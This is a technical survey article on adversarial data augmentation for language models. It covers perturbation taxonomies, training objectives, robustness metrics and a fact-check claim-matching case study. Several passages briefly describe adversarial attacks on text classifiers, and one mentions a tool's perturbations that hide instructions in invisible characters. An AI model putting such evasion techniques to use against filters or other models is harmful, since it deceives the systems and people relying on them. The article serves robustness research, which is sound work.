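# Adversarial data augmentation with a taxonomy of perturbations

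## Training on edited copies of the data

Adversarial data augmentation trains language models on altered copies of their training examples, so that a typo, a synonym or a rewording does not change the model's answer. For example, a sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive or negative, gives a positive label to the film review line "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness". Swapping two letters to turn "beautiful" into "beuatiful" flips the label to negative, as does dropping the "o" from "downbeat". Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) give this example in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*. They also tested such edits systematically on BERT, a language model that they had trained to classify reviews. They tried one-letter edits on each sentence until one changed the label, leaving short words and the first and last letter of every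 word unchanged. Accuracy fell from 90.3% to 45.8%, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Much larger models also show brittleness, the tendency of a model's answers to change when the form of an input changes but the correct answer does not. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, edited the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the drop in accuracy under the most damaging variant in each category of edit. Word-level edits such as typos and stray spaces lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5, while paraphrases lowered it by 0.4 and 5.7. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, but in another study reasoning made the drop larger for its successor, GPT-5.4. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, replaced one letter with its keyboard neighbour in a tenth of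 the words, and GPT-5.4's average accuracy over four reasoning benchmarks fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with reasoning switched off and from 90.5% to 75.8% with it on. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a study of French inputs, reports smaller losses of 0.63 to 1.79 points across six models at its highest intensity of editing, with keyboard typos again the most damaging.

Part of the explanation is that a language model processes text as tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones, and a misspelled word tends to break into unusual pieces. Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the damage to this fragmentation. Inserting "um" or "you know" lengthens the prompt but leaves the other tokens intact, and it barely affects accuracy. Their direct test of fragmentation against length gave less clear results. On 500 arithmetic problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.2% with neutral padding, 64.2%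 with keyboard typos at the same length, and 68.2% with swapped letters, which fragment words just as much. The better evidence is a regression over 4,160 examples, in which fragmentation was the strongest single predictor of a right answer turning wrong. Neither spell-checking the prompt nor asking for step-by-step reasoning reliably repaired the loss, which is one reason to consider training instead.

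### The training distribution

The training distribution gives the probability that each pair of an input and its correct answer appears in the training data. Training reduces the model's average error over that distribution. Two versions of a model can do equally well on it and still differ on every misspelled review, and nothing in ordinary training favours the version that handles misspellings. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, make the related point that minimising average loss in image classifiers works very well on ordinary inputs but often yields models that fail on adversarial ones.

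Edited copies widen the training distribution in a limited sense. Suppose a programmer misspells a fifth of the training reviews and keeps their labels. The model now trains on a mixture of four parts the old distribution and one part its misspelled version, so some text that had almost no probability before becomes more likely. The copies give the model evidence that changing the spelling doesn't change the label, but they add no new films or opinions. This evidence covers only the kinds of change the programmer thought to include, which is why people draw up taxonomies of edits.

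The theory of data augmentation is strongest for transformations that preserve the data distribution, which text perturbations may not do. In *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019) assume that a transformation leaves the distribution the same, or nearly so. For example, a photograph of a cat shifted by a few pixels is about as likely to occur as the original. When the match is exact, they prove that averaging over transformed copies reduces variance, so the result depends less on which examples happened to be in the sample. When the match is only approximate, averaging also adds bias, and augmentation may not help. They treat added noise separately because it cannot leave a distribution exactly unchanged. Paraphrases arguably come close to meeting their assumption, but typos do not, because misspelling every tenth word in a corpus changes its distribution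 substantially. The case for training on typos therefore depends on the model receiving inputs with typos later, and the variance argument does not guarantee that accuracy on clean text will improve.

### Three objectives

The differences between the methods are easiest to state as formulas. Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the training inputs and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ their correct answers. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's adjustable parameters, and let $L(\theta,x,y)$ be the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct answer $y$ a low probability on input $x$. Ordinary training looks for the $\theta$ that minimises the average loss:

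$$J_{\text{ordinary}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(\theta,x_i,y_i).$$

Data augmentation adds a term for edited copies. Let $T$ be a set of edit types, $q(t)$ the probability of choosing type $t$, and $P_t(\cdot\mid x)$ the distribution of copies $x'$ that the procedure for type $t$ produces from $x$. A weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets how much the copies count:

$$J_{\text{augmented}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(1-\lambda)\,L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\lambda\sum_{t\in T}q(t)\;\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim P_t(\cdot\mid x_i)}L(\theta,x',y_i)\Big].$$

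The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over copies from that distribution. Both terms use the same answer $y_i$, so the formula makes sense only for label-preserving edits, which do not change the correct answer.

The worst-case objective puts a maximum where the average was. Let $A(x)$ be the set of all versions of $x$ that the rules allow, $x$ itself included:

$$J_{\text{worst}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{x'\in A(x_i)}L(\theta,x',y_i).$$

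Mądry and colleagues use this objective for images, where an allowed edit changes each pixel by a small amount. Adversarial training tries to minimise the objective by repeatedly finding an edit that raises the current model's loss and training on the edited example.

Because a maximum is never smaller than an average over the same set, a low worst-case loss guarantees a low augmented loss, provided that every copy the augmentation can produce lies in $A(x)$. The converse does not hold. If a review has 100 possible letter swaps and only one flips the label, random swapping picks that one about once in a hundred draws, so it has little effect on the average loss, but it is likely to determine the worst-case loss by itself. The worst-case objective also takes more computation. A programmer can make the augmented copies before training begins, without knowing anything about the model, but the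 most damaging edit changes as $\theta$ is updated, and finding it for text requires a search over discrete candidates.

Augmentation does not need every possible copy either. *Sparse Data Augmentation for Optimization with Provable Guarantees* (Tahmasebi and Weber, 2026) compares reusing a fixed random sample of transformations at every training step with drawing new ones each time. Training has settled when the gradient, the slope of the fully averaged loss, is close to zero. To bring the gradient below a size $\varepsilon$, the fixed sample needs on the order of $\log|G|/\varepsilon^2$ draws, where $|G|$ is the number of transformations, while the standard method with fresh draws needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$. Among other conditions, the proof requires the transformations to form a group, so that each has an inverse within the set. This condition allows rearranging letters but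 rules out deleting one.

Some methods leave the text alone and alter the numbers behind it. A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and a training procedure can add noise there. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, train on $s_i+r_i$, where $s_i$ is the sequence of embeddings for $x_i$ and $r_i$ is a step of length $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the probability of the correct answer fastest:

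$$r_i=-\varepsilon\,\frac{g_i}{\lVert g_i\rVert_2},\qquad g_i=\nabla_{s}\log p(y_i\mid s_i;\theta).$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, $g_i$ is the gradient of its logarithm with respect to the embeddings, and $\lVert g_i\rVert_2$ is the length of that gradient. This has the form of a worst-case objective, with a small ball around the embeddings in place of $A(x)$. But the altered vectors don't correspond to words, so no user could type them, and Miyato and colleagues offer the method only as regularisation, to prevent overfitting. Random noise of the same size works less well, because in a space of many dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient. In their experiments, every adversarial variant beat every random one. *NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) adds noise to embeddings to get better answers in general.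 This raised LLaMA-2-7B's score on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, from 29.79% to 64.69%, but neither this result nor Miyato and colleagues' is evidence about how models handle typos.

Researchers use the term "adversarial training" more loosely than these formulas suggest. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, list data augmentation as one branch of adversarial training, and Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, use the term for training on random typos. A practical test is to call a method adversarial training if the choice of edit depends on the current model, and augmentation otherwise.

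### Gap and level

Clean accuracy is the share of unedited test inputs that a model answers correctly, and perturbed accuracy is the same share on edited ones. Write $C$ and $P$ for the two. The accuracy gap is $C-P$, and relative degradation is $(C-P)/C$. Perturbed accuracy means little until the evaluator says where the edits came from. Random edits match the augmented objective. The most damaging allowed edit matches the worst-case one, and for that Pruthi and colleagues define accuracy, over $m$ test inputs, as

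$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min_{x'\in A(x_j)}\mathbf{1}[f(x')=y_j],$$

where $f(x')$ is the model's answer and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. One successful edit is enough to lose the point.

The gap is the easiest of these numbers to misread. Consider two invented models:

| | Clean accuracy | Perturbed accuracy | Accuracy gap | Relative degradation |
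|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 22% |
| Second model | 80% | 68% | 12 points | 15% |

The second model has the smaller gap and the smaller relative degradation, but it is less accurate on both tests. A team whose training turned the first model into the second would have lost ten points on clean text and two on edited text, and could still report that it had cut the accuracy gap by 40%. Even a classifier that labels every text "positive" has a gap of zero.

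Similarly, Zhu and colleagues found that keyboard typos lower Mistral-7B's accuracy from 58.8% to 47.6%, and that of GPT-5.4 with reasoning from 90.5% to 75.8%. Mistral-7B is more robust by the absolute drop (11.2 points against 14.7) but less robust by the relative drop (19% against 16%). For someone choosing a model to answer misspelled questions, both measures matter much less than the 28-point difference in accuracy under typos. The absolute drop is informative when clean accuracies are about equal, as they are for GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning. Its drops of 14.7 points with reasoning and 9.3 without reflect a real difference in sensitivity.

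Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that turn a right answer into a wrong one. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a documentation page for a software library that runs such attacks, gives an example. A classifier labelled 157 of 200 reviews correctly, or 78.5%. The attack skipped the 43 reviews the classifier already had wrong and succeeded on 128 of the other 157, a success rate of 81.5%. That left 29 of 200 correct, an accuracy under attack of 14.5%. Because the attack only turns right answers into wrong ones, its success rate equals the relative degradation, which here is $(78.5-14.5)/78.5$, or 81.5%. It therefore has the same weakness, and a falling success rate is an improvement only if accuracy under attack rises.

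Random edits can also turn wrong answers into right ones, and the gap measures only the net change. If ten answers in a hundred go from right to wrong and six from wrong to right, the gap is four points although sixteen answers changed. Romanou and colleagues address this by splitting the variance in correctness into two parts. One part comes from some questions being harder than others, and the other from models answering the same question correctly in one version and incorrectly in another. Their brittleness score is the second part's share of the total, which reaches about half for some models. They ran each prompt only once, so some of that share may be randomness in the models' output.

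### Origins

Training with noise predates language models. Belinkov and Bisk cite work from 1992 that used it to expose neural networks to samples from outside the training distribution. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, date serious interest in misspelled text to the years after 2010, when user-written content spread across the web. In 2017 Belinkov and Bisk swapped two letters in every longer word of French text, and a translation model's score on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale to 100, fell from 42.5 to 10.5. Retraining on swapped text brought the score on such text back to 42.6. The same year Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a distractor to the end of each paragraph in a question-answering test. Each distractor was a sentence that resembled the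 question but didn't answer it. Across sixteen models the average F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75% to 36%. When they retrained one model on automatically generated distractors, its score on text with distractors rose from 34.8 to 70.4, while its score on clean text fell only from 75.8 to 75.1. But the retrained model scored just 39.2 when they moved the distractor to the front of the paragraph and changed the stock of fake answers. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence. Results with real misspellings were also mixed. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports that training with random letter edits recovered between 20% and 50% of the BLEU lost to human spelling errors. Pruthi and colleagues found that adversarial training raised BERT's accuracy under the worst single letter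 swap only from 64.1% to 69.2%, while using a separate word-recognition model to correct the spelling first raised it to 88.3%. Sperduti and Moreo find fewer papers on misspellings and few new methods for handling them since large language models arrived, probably because experiments on such models are so expensive.

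## How edits are sorted into types

Most taxonomies sort edits by the unit of text that changes, by where the change comes from, or by the model's task. Whoever designs one also has to decide when two similar edits belong to the same type. For example, the question-answering model that Jia and Liang retrained in 2017 could handle distractors at the end of a paragraph, but not ones at the front that used different fake answers. Counting these as one type or two determines which edits go into training and which weaknesses a test can reveal.

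### Unit, source and task

The most common way to sort edits is by the unit of text they change, such as a character or a word. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021) uses seven character-level edits and seven word-level ones. At the character level, a program inserts, deletes, replaces, swaps or repeats a letter, changes the case of a word, or substitutes a common misspelling from a Wikipedia list. At the word level, it deletes or repeats a word, substitutes synonyms, adds or removes a negation, reorders neighbouring words, or changes a verb's tense or number. The main appeal of these edits is that code can apply them all without information about who wrote the text or what it is for.

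But the unit of text an edit changes is a poor guide to how much it lowers a model's score. BERT, trained to classify questions by the kind of answer they ask for, scored 90.4 out of 100 on clean questions. Repeating a word lowered that score by 1.1 points and changing a verb's tense by 1.4, while substituting synonyms lowered it by 24.7. Common misspellings lowered it by 32 points, more than twice as much as any random letter edit. Some of this difference may come from how much text each edit changes. Repetition changes one word, whereas the synonym edit can replace several, turning "precious stone" into "valued rock".

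*Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) controls the amount of editing by changing a fixed fraction $s$ of each text, set at 5%, 10% or 20%. A text of $C$ characters gets $\lfloor sC\rfloor$ character edits and a text of $n$ words gets $\lfloor sn\rfloor$ word edits, where the brackets mean rounding down. Character-level and word-level edits are still not comparable on short texts. One of Moradi and Samwald's test questions, "How many hearts does an octopus have?", has 37 characters and seven words, so it gets one, three and seven character edits at the three severities, but zero, zero and one word edits. Because rounding down can leave short questions with no word edits, a test set of them would make word-level edits look safer than they are.

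Other taxonomies extend the scale to larger edits. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) has five levels: character, word, syntax, paraphrase and rambling. For each level, it asks a language model for ten rewrites of a query and keeps five distinct ones. The character-level prompt covers slips onto neighbouring keys, missing letters, swapped letters and lookalikes such as "b3st", so a poor result at that level could come from any of them. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists character editing, word substitution and paraphrasing, and adds universal adversarial perturbations. These are phrases, often nonsensical, that cause errors when an attacker appends them to any text of a given class. The list therefore sorts the first three types by the size of the edit and the fourth by its effect on a model.

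Romanou and colleagues sort edits by the part of the prompt they change. Their categories are edits to words, added context such as a persona, paraphrases, and padding, which means stray quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at the start and end. The categories show differences between models that an average would hide. Padding lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 21.6 points and GPT-5's by only 0.8, although word edits lowered both by a little over 9. But each figure comes from the most damaging variant in its category, so a category with more variants has more chances to look harmful.

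Sorting by source starts with the people who write the inputs. *Reliability Testing for Natural Language Processing Systems* (2021) defines a "dimension" as an axis along which language varies in the real world. It criticizes calling unfamiliar input "noisy" and recommends that testers consider the specific communities a system will serve. A typist's dropped letter and a Nigerian Pidgin spelling are therefore different types, even though both change characters. Sorting this way helps a team decide which edits to include, but it makes the program that generates them harder to write, because the program has to imitate how people actually mistype or how speakers of a dialect write.

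The task matters because the same edit can change the correct output in one task but not in another. Moradi and Samwald's negation edit turns a question into "What planet is not known as the 'red' planet?" The question still asks for a planet, so a model that classifies questions by type should give the same label, and BERT's score fell by only 1.3 points. A question-answering system, however, should now give a different answer. Some edits, such as renaming a variable in a program, apply only to particular tasks.

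*NL-Augmenter*, by Dhole, Gangal and colleagues, illustrates the range of edits with versions of the sentence "John likes expensive Italian pizzas." The table sorts six of these versions by unit and likely source, along with a typo and a negation for comparison.

| Edited sentence | Unit changed | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Johm likes expensive Italian pizzas. | Character | Slip on the keyboard |
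| Jo4n lik3s 3xpensiv3 1talian pizzas. | Character | Internet slang, or an attempt to evade a filter |
| John likes expensive Italienisch pizzas. | Word | Writer who mixes English and German |
| John likes expensive Italian food. | Word | Loose wording |
| John does not like expensive Italian pizzas. | Word | Someone contradicting the original |
| John is fond of expensive Italian pizzas. | Phrase | Rewording |
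| Expensive Italian pizzas, John likes. | Sentence | Emphasis or a playful style |
| John is a big fan of Italy, especially of the rich and cheap pizzas. | Sentence | Automatic paraphrase |

Whether an edit is label-preserving depends on the task, so it cannot be determined from the edit's unit or source. A sentiment classifier should label every version positive except the negation. A system that must name the dish John likes cannot do so after "pizzas" becomes "food", and the automatic paraphrase changes expensive pizzas to cheap ones. A system that retrieves fact-checks about John's tastes should return the same article for the negation as for the original.

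### Toolkits

Writing these edits from scratch for every study is slow, so researchers have built shared collections. Dhole and colleagues built NL-Augmenter at a workshop where participants submitted Python code instead of papers. At least two reviewers examined each submission, and they rejected edits that changed the meaning in ways nobody could measure. The organisers accepted 117 transformations and 23 filters from 170 submissions. By the project's own count, TextFlint had 80 transformations at the time, TextAttack had 19, and CheckList, a library for testing specific linguistic abilities, had 12.

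A transformation takes a text and returns one or more edited versions. A filter leaves the text unchanged and returns true or false, depending, for example, on whether the text is toxic, contains numbers or exceeds a certain length. This selects a subset on which to measure accuracy separately. Filters are useful when an edit is hard to simulate. For example, a team with enough real tweets that mix languages can select those instead of simulating them.

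NL-Augmenter sorts transformations with tags rather than by a single principle. Each transformation has tags for its linguistic level, the tasks and languages it suits, whether it preserves meaning and grammar, and whether it uses rules or a model. A user can therefore look for rule-based character edits for German text classification. A single hierarchy would fit badly, since 25 of the 92 tags for linguistic level are "multiple".

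Contributors also tested the transformations on four classifiers. One of them, RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, judged whether one sentence follows from another. Its accuracy fell by 31 points under character-level edits and by 4.4 under lexical edits, which change individual words. The character figure comes from a single transformation, while the lexical figure is an average over 30. The lexical edits also left about a third of the sentences unchanged, but correcting for that would not close the gap. Surprisingly, edits tagged as always preserving meaning lowered this model's accuracy by 11.2 points, compared with 4.8 for edits tagged as possibly changing it. The contributors chose the tags, and Dhole and colleagues acknowledge that some edits may not work as intended. They also suggest that models may rely more on surface forms than on meaning.

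*perturber* (Tran, 2026), a newer tool than NL-Augmenter, aims at consistency. It is an open-source service and Python library with 68 perturbations in 11 families. Each call applies exactly one edit. The caller supplies the text, the name of the edit, its settings and a numeric seed that fixes the random choices. The same call always returns the same output, except for sixteen rewrites that call a language model and can vary from run to run. To combine edits, the caller feeds one output into the next call, and the order matters. Capitalising "hello world" and then deleting the space gives "HelloWorld", while the reverse order gives "Helloworld".

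This strictness is needed because two studies reporting results for "typos" may have made different edits. Pruthi and colleagues, for example, searched for a single letter edit that changed the answer, while Zhu and colleagues edited a tenth of the words. Perturber has separate entries for random typos, typos modelled on how people mistype, and typos that a language model writes.

Each entry also has a flag for whether a real user could plausibly produce the edit without changing the meaning. Eight entries do not qualify, including ones that hide instructions in invisible characters. Tran used a second language model to judge whether the edits preserved meaning. The formatting, normalisation and padding families scored a perfect 1.00 and word-level edits scored 0.74, compared with 0.15 for edits outside the tool's scope. The check used only six input texts. The flag does not account for the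 user's task, so someone building a training set still has to decide which edits leave the labels correct.

### From taxonomy to trained model

In *When Claims Evolve*, Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) start with a taxonomy of edits and end with a retrained model. Their task is claim matching, which means finding an existing fact-check for a social media claim so that nobody has to check it again. An embedding model converts the claim and every fact-check into lists of numbers, and the system ranks the fact-checks by how close their numbers are to the claim's. People alter claims as they pass them on, and the system should still rank the right fact-check highly when they do.

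They sort edits by source, using six types that fact-checkers encounter. Five have a low and a high noise level:

| Edit type | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|
| Casing | Standard capitalisation | Everything in capitals |
| Typos, slang and abbreviations | Rewrite closest to the original | Rewrite furthest from the original |
| Negation | One negation | Two negations |
| Entity replacement | One name changed | All names changed |
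| Rewriting by a language model | Rewrite closest to the original | Rewrite furthest from the original |
| Dialect | African American English, Nigerian Pidgin, Singlish and Jamaican Patois, all at one level | |

Distance here is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The high-noise version, which Magomere and colleagues call the worst case, has the greatest distance but does not necessarily do the most damage. For the embedding model all-distilroberta-v1, the lighter typos did slightly more damage than the heavier ones. The choice of edit never depends on the model being trained, so this is data augmentation rather than adversarial training.

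The negation type makes sense only for this task. "Covid-19 is only as deadly as the seasonal flu" becomes "Covid-19 is not as deadly as the seasonal flu", and the high-noise version adds "It is not true that" to the start of the negated claim. The same fact-check is relevant to all three versions. For a model that classifies claims as true or false, the single negation would need a new label.

A small program makes the casing edits, and GPT-4o generates the rest in two steps. First, it receives the claim and its fact-check and proposes five rewrites of the required type. Then GPT-4o is prompted separately to verify each rewrite, accepting it only if the fact-check still applies, the main claim is the same, and the text reads like something a social media user might write. The verification prompt includes an example in which three dialect versions of a claim about the term "China virus" pass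 and a fourth fails because it says "Bejing virus" instead.

Three of the authors checked 60 rewrites by hand, 20 each for typos, entity replacement and dialect, and found the intended edit in 96.70% of them. Every rewrite the verifier had accepted was valid, but its recall, the share of valid rewrites that it accepted, was only 55.67%. If these rates held for a batch of 1,000 candidates, 967 would be valid, and the verifier would accept about 538 of those and discard about 429.

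That sum misreads both rates. The 96.70% counts rewrites that contain the right kind of edit, which is not the same as being valid. The recall depends on how the authors drew the sample, which was half accepted and half rejected rewrites by design. Working back from the recall for each type, 54 of the 60 were valid: all 30 accepted ones and 24 of the 30 rejected ones. What this means for 1,000 candidates depends on how many the verifier accepts in normal use:

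| Share accepted | Kept | Valid but discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | about 400 |
| 70% | 700 | about 240 |
| 90% | 900 | about 80 |

The number of candidates lost could therefore be large or modest. Candidates are easy to generate, so which ones are lost matters more than how many. More rewrites failed at high noise. Of 202 test claims, 181 had a valid single negation but only 148 had a valid double one. If the verifier rejects heavy edits that were valid, the model trains on a milder set than the taxonomy describes. The perfect precision was measured on 30 cases, so the true error rate could be nearly 10%. The check also left out negation, where mistakes seem especially likely.

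### Weaknesses by type

Magomere and colleagues score rankings with mean average precision over the top 20 results, or MAP@20. When each claim has one correct fact-check, the formula for $m$ claims is

$$\text{MAP@20}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\mathbf{1}[r_j\le 20]}{r_j},$$

where $r_j$ is the position of the correct fact-check in the ranking for claim $j$. A claim earns 1 if its fact-check comes first, 0.5 if it comes second, and 0 if it is missing from the top 20. The authors measured the change from unedited to edited claims for twelve retrieval methods on two sets of tweets, always comparing the same claims. On the set with short fact-checks, CheckThat22, the changes for four of them were as follows, in points on a scale to 100:

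| Model | All capitals | Light typos | One negation | All names changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-distilroberta-v1 | −35.4 | −15.8 | +1.8 | −5.4 |
| sentence-t5-large | −9.9 | −2.1 | −27.2 | −5.4 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.0 | −8.3 | +0.2 | −9.8 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | −0.6 | +0.7 | −0.5 | −0.3 |

The casing losses occur because some models have case-sensitive tokenizers, which split text into tokens in a way that makes "apple" and "APPLE" different tokens. The all-mpnet-base-v2 model ignores case and had no such loss. Converting all text to lower case can deal with the problem without retraining.

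The losses on negated claims probably come from Sentence-T5's training data. The model was trained partly on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This training pushed contradictory sentences apart, including claims and their negations, which is useful for many purposes but bad for finding fact-checks. Training on negated claims would therefore have to undo something the model was trained to do, unlike training it to tolerate typos.

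NV-Embed-v2, which is built on a language model with seven billion parameters, was barely affected on this set. On the other set, where the targets are full fact-check articles, changing all the names lowered its score by 13 points. Many search systems also pass the top results to a reranker, a slower model meant to improve their order. On CheckThat22, a single negation lowered NV-Embed-v2's score by 0.5 points without a reranker and 7.6 points with one, because the reranker handled negation poorly. Robustness to an edit type therefore depends on the whole system and the data, and testing one component can miss the problem.

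### What the edited copies contributed

For training, Magomere and colleagues chose all-mpnet-base-v2, a small and popular model, and four edit types: typos, negation, entity replacement and dialect. They ran the generator on the training claims and got 11,593 pairs, each containing an original claim and an edited version. They then paired the edited versions of each claim with one another, for example a typo version with a dialect version, which raised the total to 70,954 pairs.

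The training method is distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Both start as copies of the same model, and only the student changes. For a batch $B$ of pairs $(s_j,t_j)$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j\in B}\Big[\lVert M(s_j)-\hat M(s_j)\rVert^2+\lVert M(s_j)-\hat M(t_j)\rVert^2\Big],$$

where $M$ is the teacher's embedding and $\hat M$ the student's. The first term keeps the student's embedding of $s_j$ where the teacher put it, and the second pulls the embedding of the other version, $t_j$, to the same place. No fact-checks enter the formula, so this training data needs no human labels. One side effect comes from the added pairs. When $s_j$ is itself an edited claim, the target is the teacher's embedding of edited text, which may be a poor one. A version that appears in several pairs gets several targets and ends up somewhere near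 their average.

The table compares distillation with two alternatives, and includes all the combinations. Fine-tuning trains the model on 1,195 claims with their correct fact-checks and uses no edited copies. Normalisation leaves the model unchanged and has GPT-4o rewrite each incoming claim in standard English before the search. The test data are CheckThat22 and 721 claims from a different source, mostly WhatsApp tiplines run by fact-checking organisations. The four middle columns give MAP@20 on edited claims, followed in brackets by the gap in points between the unedited and edited versions. A negative gap means the edited claims scored higher. The last column gives MAP@20 on the unedited claims from the new source.

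| Method | Typos | Negation | Names | Pidgin | New source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 (8) | 0.74 (4) | 0.66 (10) | 0.65 (9) | 0.525 |
| Distillation | 0.73 (10) | 0.81 (3) | 0.77 (6) | 0.80 (1) | 0.539 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.77 (13) | 0.85 (5) | 0.80 (9) | 0.80 (8) | 0.598 |
| Normalisation | 0.78 (−1) | 0.79 (1) | 0.75 (1) | 0.73 (1) | 0.580 |
| Distillation and fine-tuning | 0.78 (11) | 0.84 (4) | 0.81 (9) | 0.84 (3) | 0.599 |
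| Distillation and normalisation | 0.83 (0) | 0.82 (7) | 0.84 (0) | 0.82 (0) | 0.589 |
| Fine-tuning and normalisation | 0.89 (0) | 0.87 (−2) | 0.87 (2) | 0.86 (2) | 0.621 |
| All three | 0.88 (2) | 0.85 (5) | 0.89 (0) | 0.87 (2) | 0.616 |

On tweets, distillation raised scores on edited claims by 5 to 15 points and shrank the gap between unedited and edited claims from 9 points to 1 for Nigerian Pidgin. The gap for typos grew from 8 points to 10, but only because the score on the unedited versions rose even faster, from 0.76 to 0.83. That rise is a little surprising, since the loss doesn't reward finding the right fact-check. It may have happened because the unedited tweets are already full of slang and abbreviations, so a model that has learned to ignore these matches the tweets better to the formal language of a fact-check.

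Yet fine-tuning, which used no edited copies, did better than distillation on edited claims for three of the four types and equalled it on the fourth. Learning the task well raised scores on both edited and unedited claims. Adding distillation to fine-tuning raised the Pidgin score from 0.80 to 0.84, but moved the other three up or down by only 0.01, which is about two claims in a test set of about 200.

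Distillation alone raised MAP@20 on claims from the new source only from 0.525 to 0.539. With 721 claims, that is equivalent to about ten fact-checks moving from outside the top 20 to first place. Distillation added 0.001 to the score when combined with fine-tuning and 0.009 when combined with normalisation, but lowered it by 0.005 when combined with both. Magomere and colleagues correctly report a 10-point improvement on this set, but it comes from the best combination, fine-tuning with normalisation, which does not include distillation.

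Normalisation needs a call to a large model for every search, and GPT-4o refused to process two claims with sensitive political or religious content. The results on tweets may also overstate how well it works, because GPT-4o had written most of the edits it was undoing, and the normalisation prompt names typos, double negations and dialect. This problem does not affect the gain of 5.5 points on the new source. Edited copies look like the least valuable of the three remedies here for a team that has labelled pairs and can afford the calls. They make more sense for a team without labelled pairs or the budget for calls, since the edited pairs cost little to generate and the finished model runs as fast as before.

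### What a taxonomy buys

A taxonomy lets a team describe what it has covered specifically enough for others to check, as in "we trained on typos, negation, names and four dialects" rather than "we trained on varied data". The number of types is less informative because it depends on how finely the taxonomy divides edits, so a list of six types can be broader than a list of twenty. For example, Magomere and colleagues' single type for typos and slang overlaps with several of perturber's 68 entries.

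Separate results for each type are probably the larger benefit, because an average can hide different weaknesses. Averaged over all fourteen edited versions of CheckThat22, all-distilroberta-v1 lost 6.0 points and sentence-t5-large lost 4.8. But capital letters severely hurt one model and negation the other, so they need different remedies. A team that saw only the averages might generate thousands of typos, which would fix neither weakness.

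Sorting edits into types also lets researchers leave one type out of training and test on it. A random split of edited examples can't do this, because the same kinds of edit appear in both the training and test sets. Magomere and colleagues report a small comparison of this sort with RoLASER, an embedding model that another group had distilled on rule-generated typos and similar user errors. RoLASER beat the original model, LASER, on typos but improved only marginally on dialect.

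One objection to sorting edits into types is that no list is complete. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, give the example of a chatbot that must disclose that it is a machine when a user asks. Users can ask this in a nearly unlimited number of ways, from "Are you a Robot?" to "Am i texting to a real human?", and missing one could have legal consequences. Magomere and colleagues describe their six types as representative but not exhaustive.

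Each type is a procedure for editing text, so even a short taxonomy can cover an enormous number of inputs. A typo generator, for example, can produce more misspellings than anyone could write down. To check whether the taxonomy covers the inputs that matter, a team can sample real messages and count how many contain a change that no type describes. If few do, the missing types may have little effect on average accuracy. Gaps are much more serious when an attacker is looking for them, because the attacker needs only one edit that the taxonomy omits.

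Casadio and colleagues want guarantees that cover more than individual sentences. They embed a question together with several edited versions, draw a box around the resulting points, and use a program to prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere inside the box. Few of the infinitely many points in the box correspond to actual sentences, and some of those sentences may differ in meaning from the original question. When they asked the language model Vicuna to rephrase a question about whether the user was talking to a human, it produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If that sentence falls inside the box, the proof guarantees that the classifier will answer it wrongly. The method also relies on character, word and sentence edits to place the box, so it is limited by the list of edits it starts with.

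The WhatsApp claims, which came from a new source, suggest that the edit types also miss some of the ways claims differ. Before any retraining, all-mpnet-base-v2 scored between 0.74 and 0.78 on unedited tweets and 0.525 on the WhatsApp claims. The two sets use different pools of fact-checks, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the difference is more than twice as large as the loss from any of the four edit types in the training comparison. The WhatsApp claims were longer, covered different topics and came from a different period, and no typo or dialect generator would have produced them from the tweets.

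## Edits that keep the right answer and edits that change it

In data augmentation each edited copy inherits the label of its original, so whoever designs the edits is betting that none of them changes the correct answer. To state the bet exactly, let $O_T(x)$ be the answer that a careful person would give to input $x$ in task $T$. An edit that turns $x$ into $x'$ is label-preserving for that task when

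$$O_T(x')=O_T(x).$$

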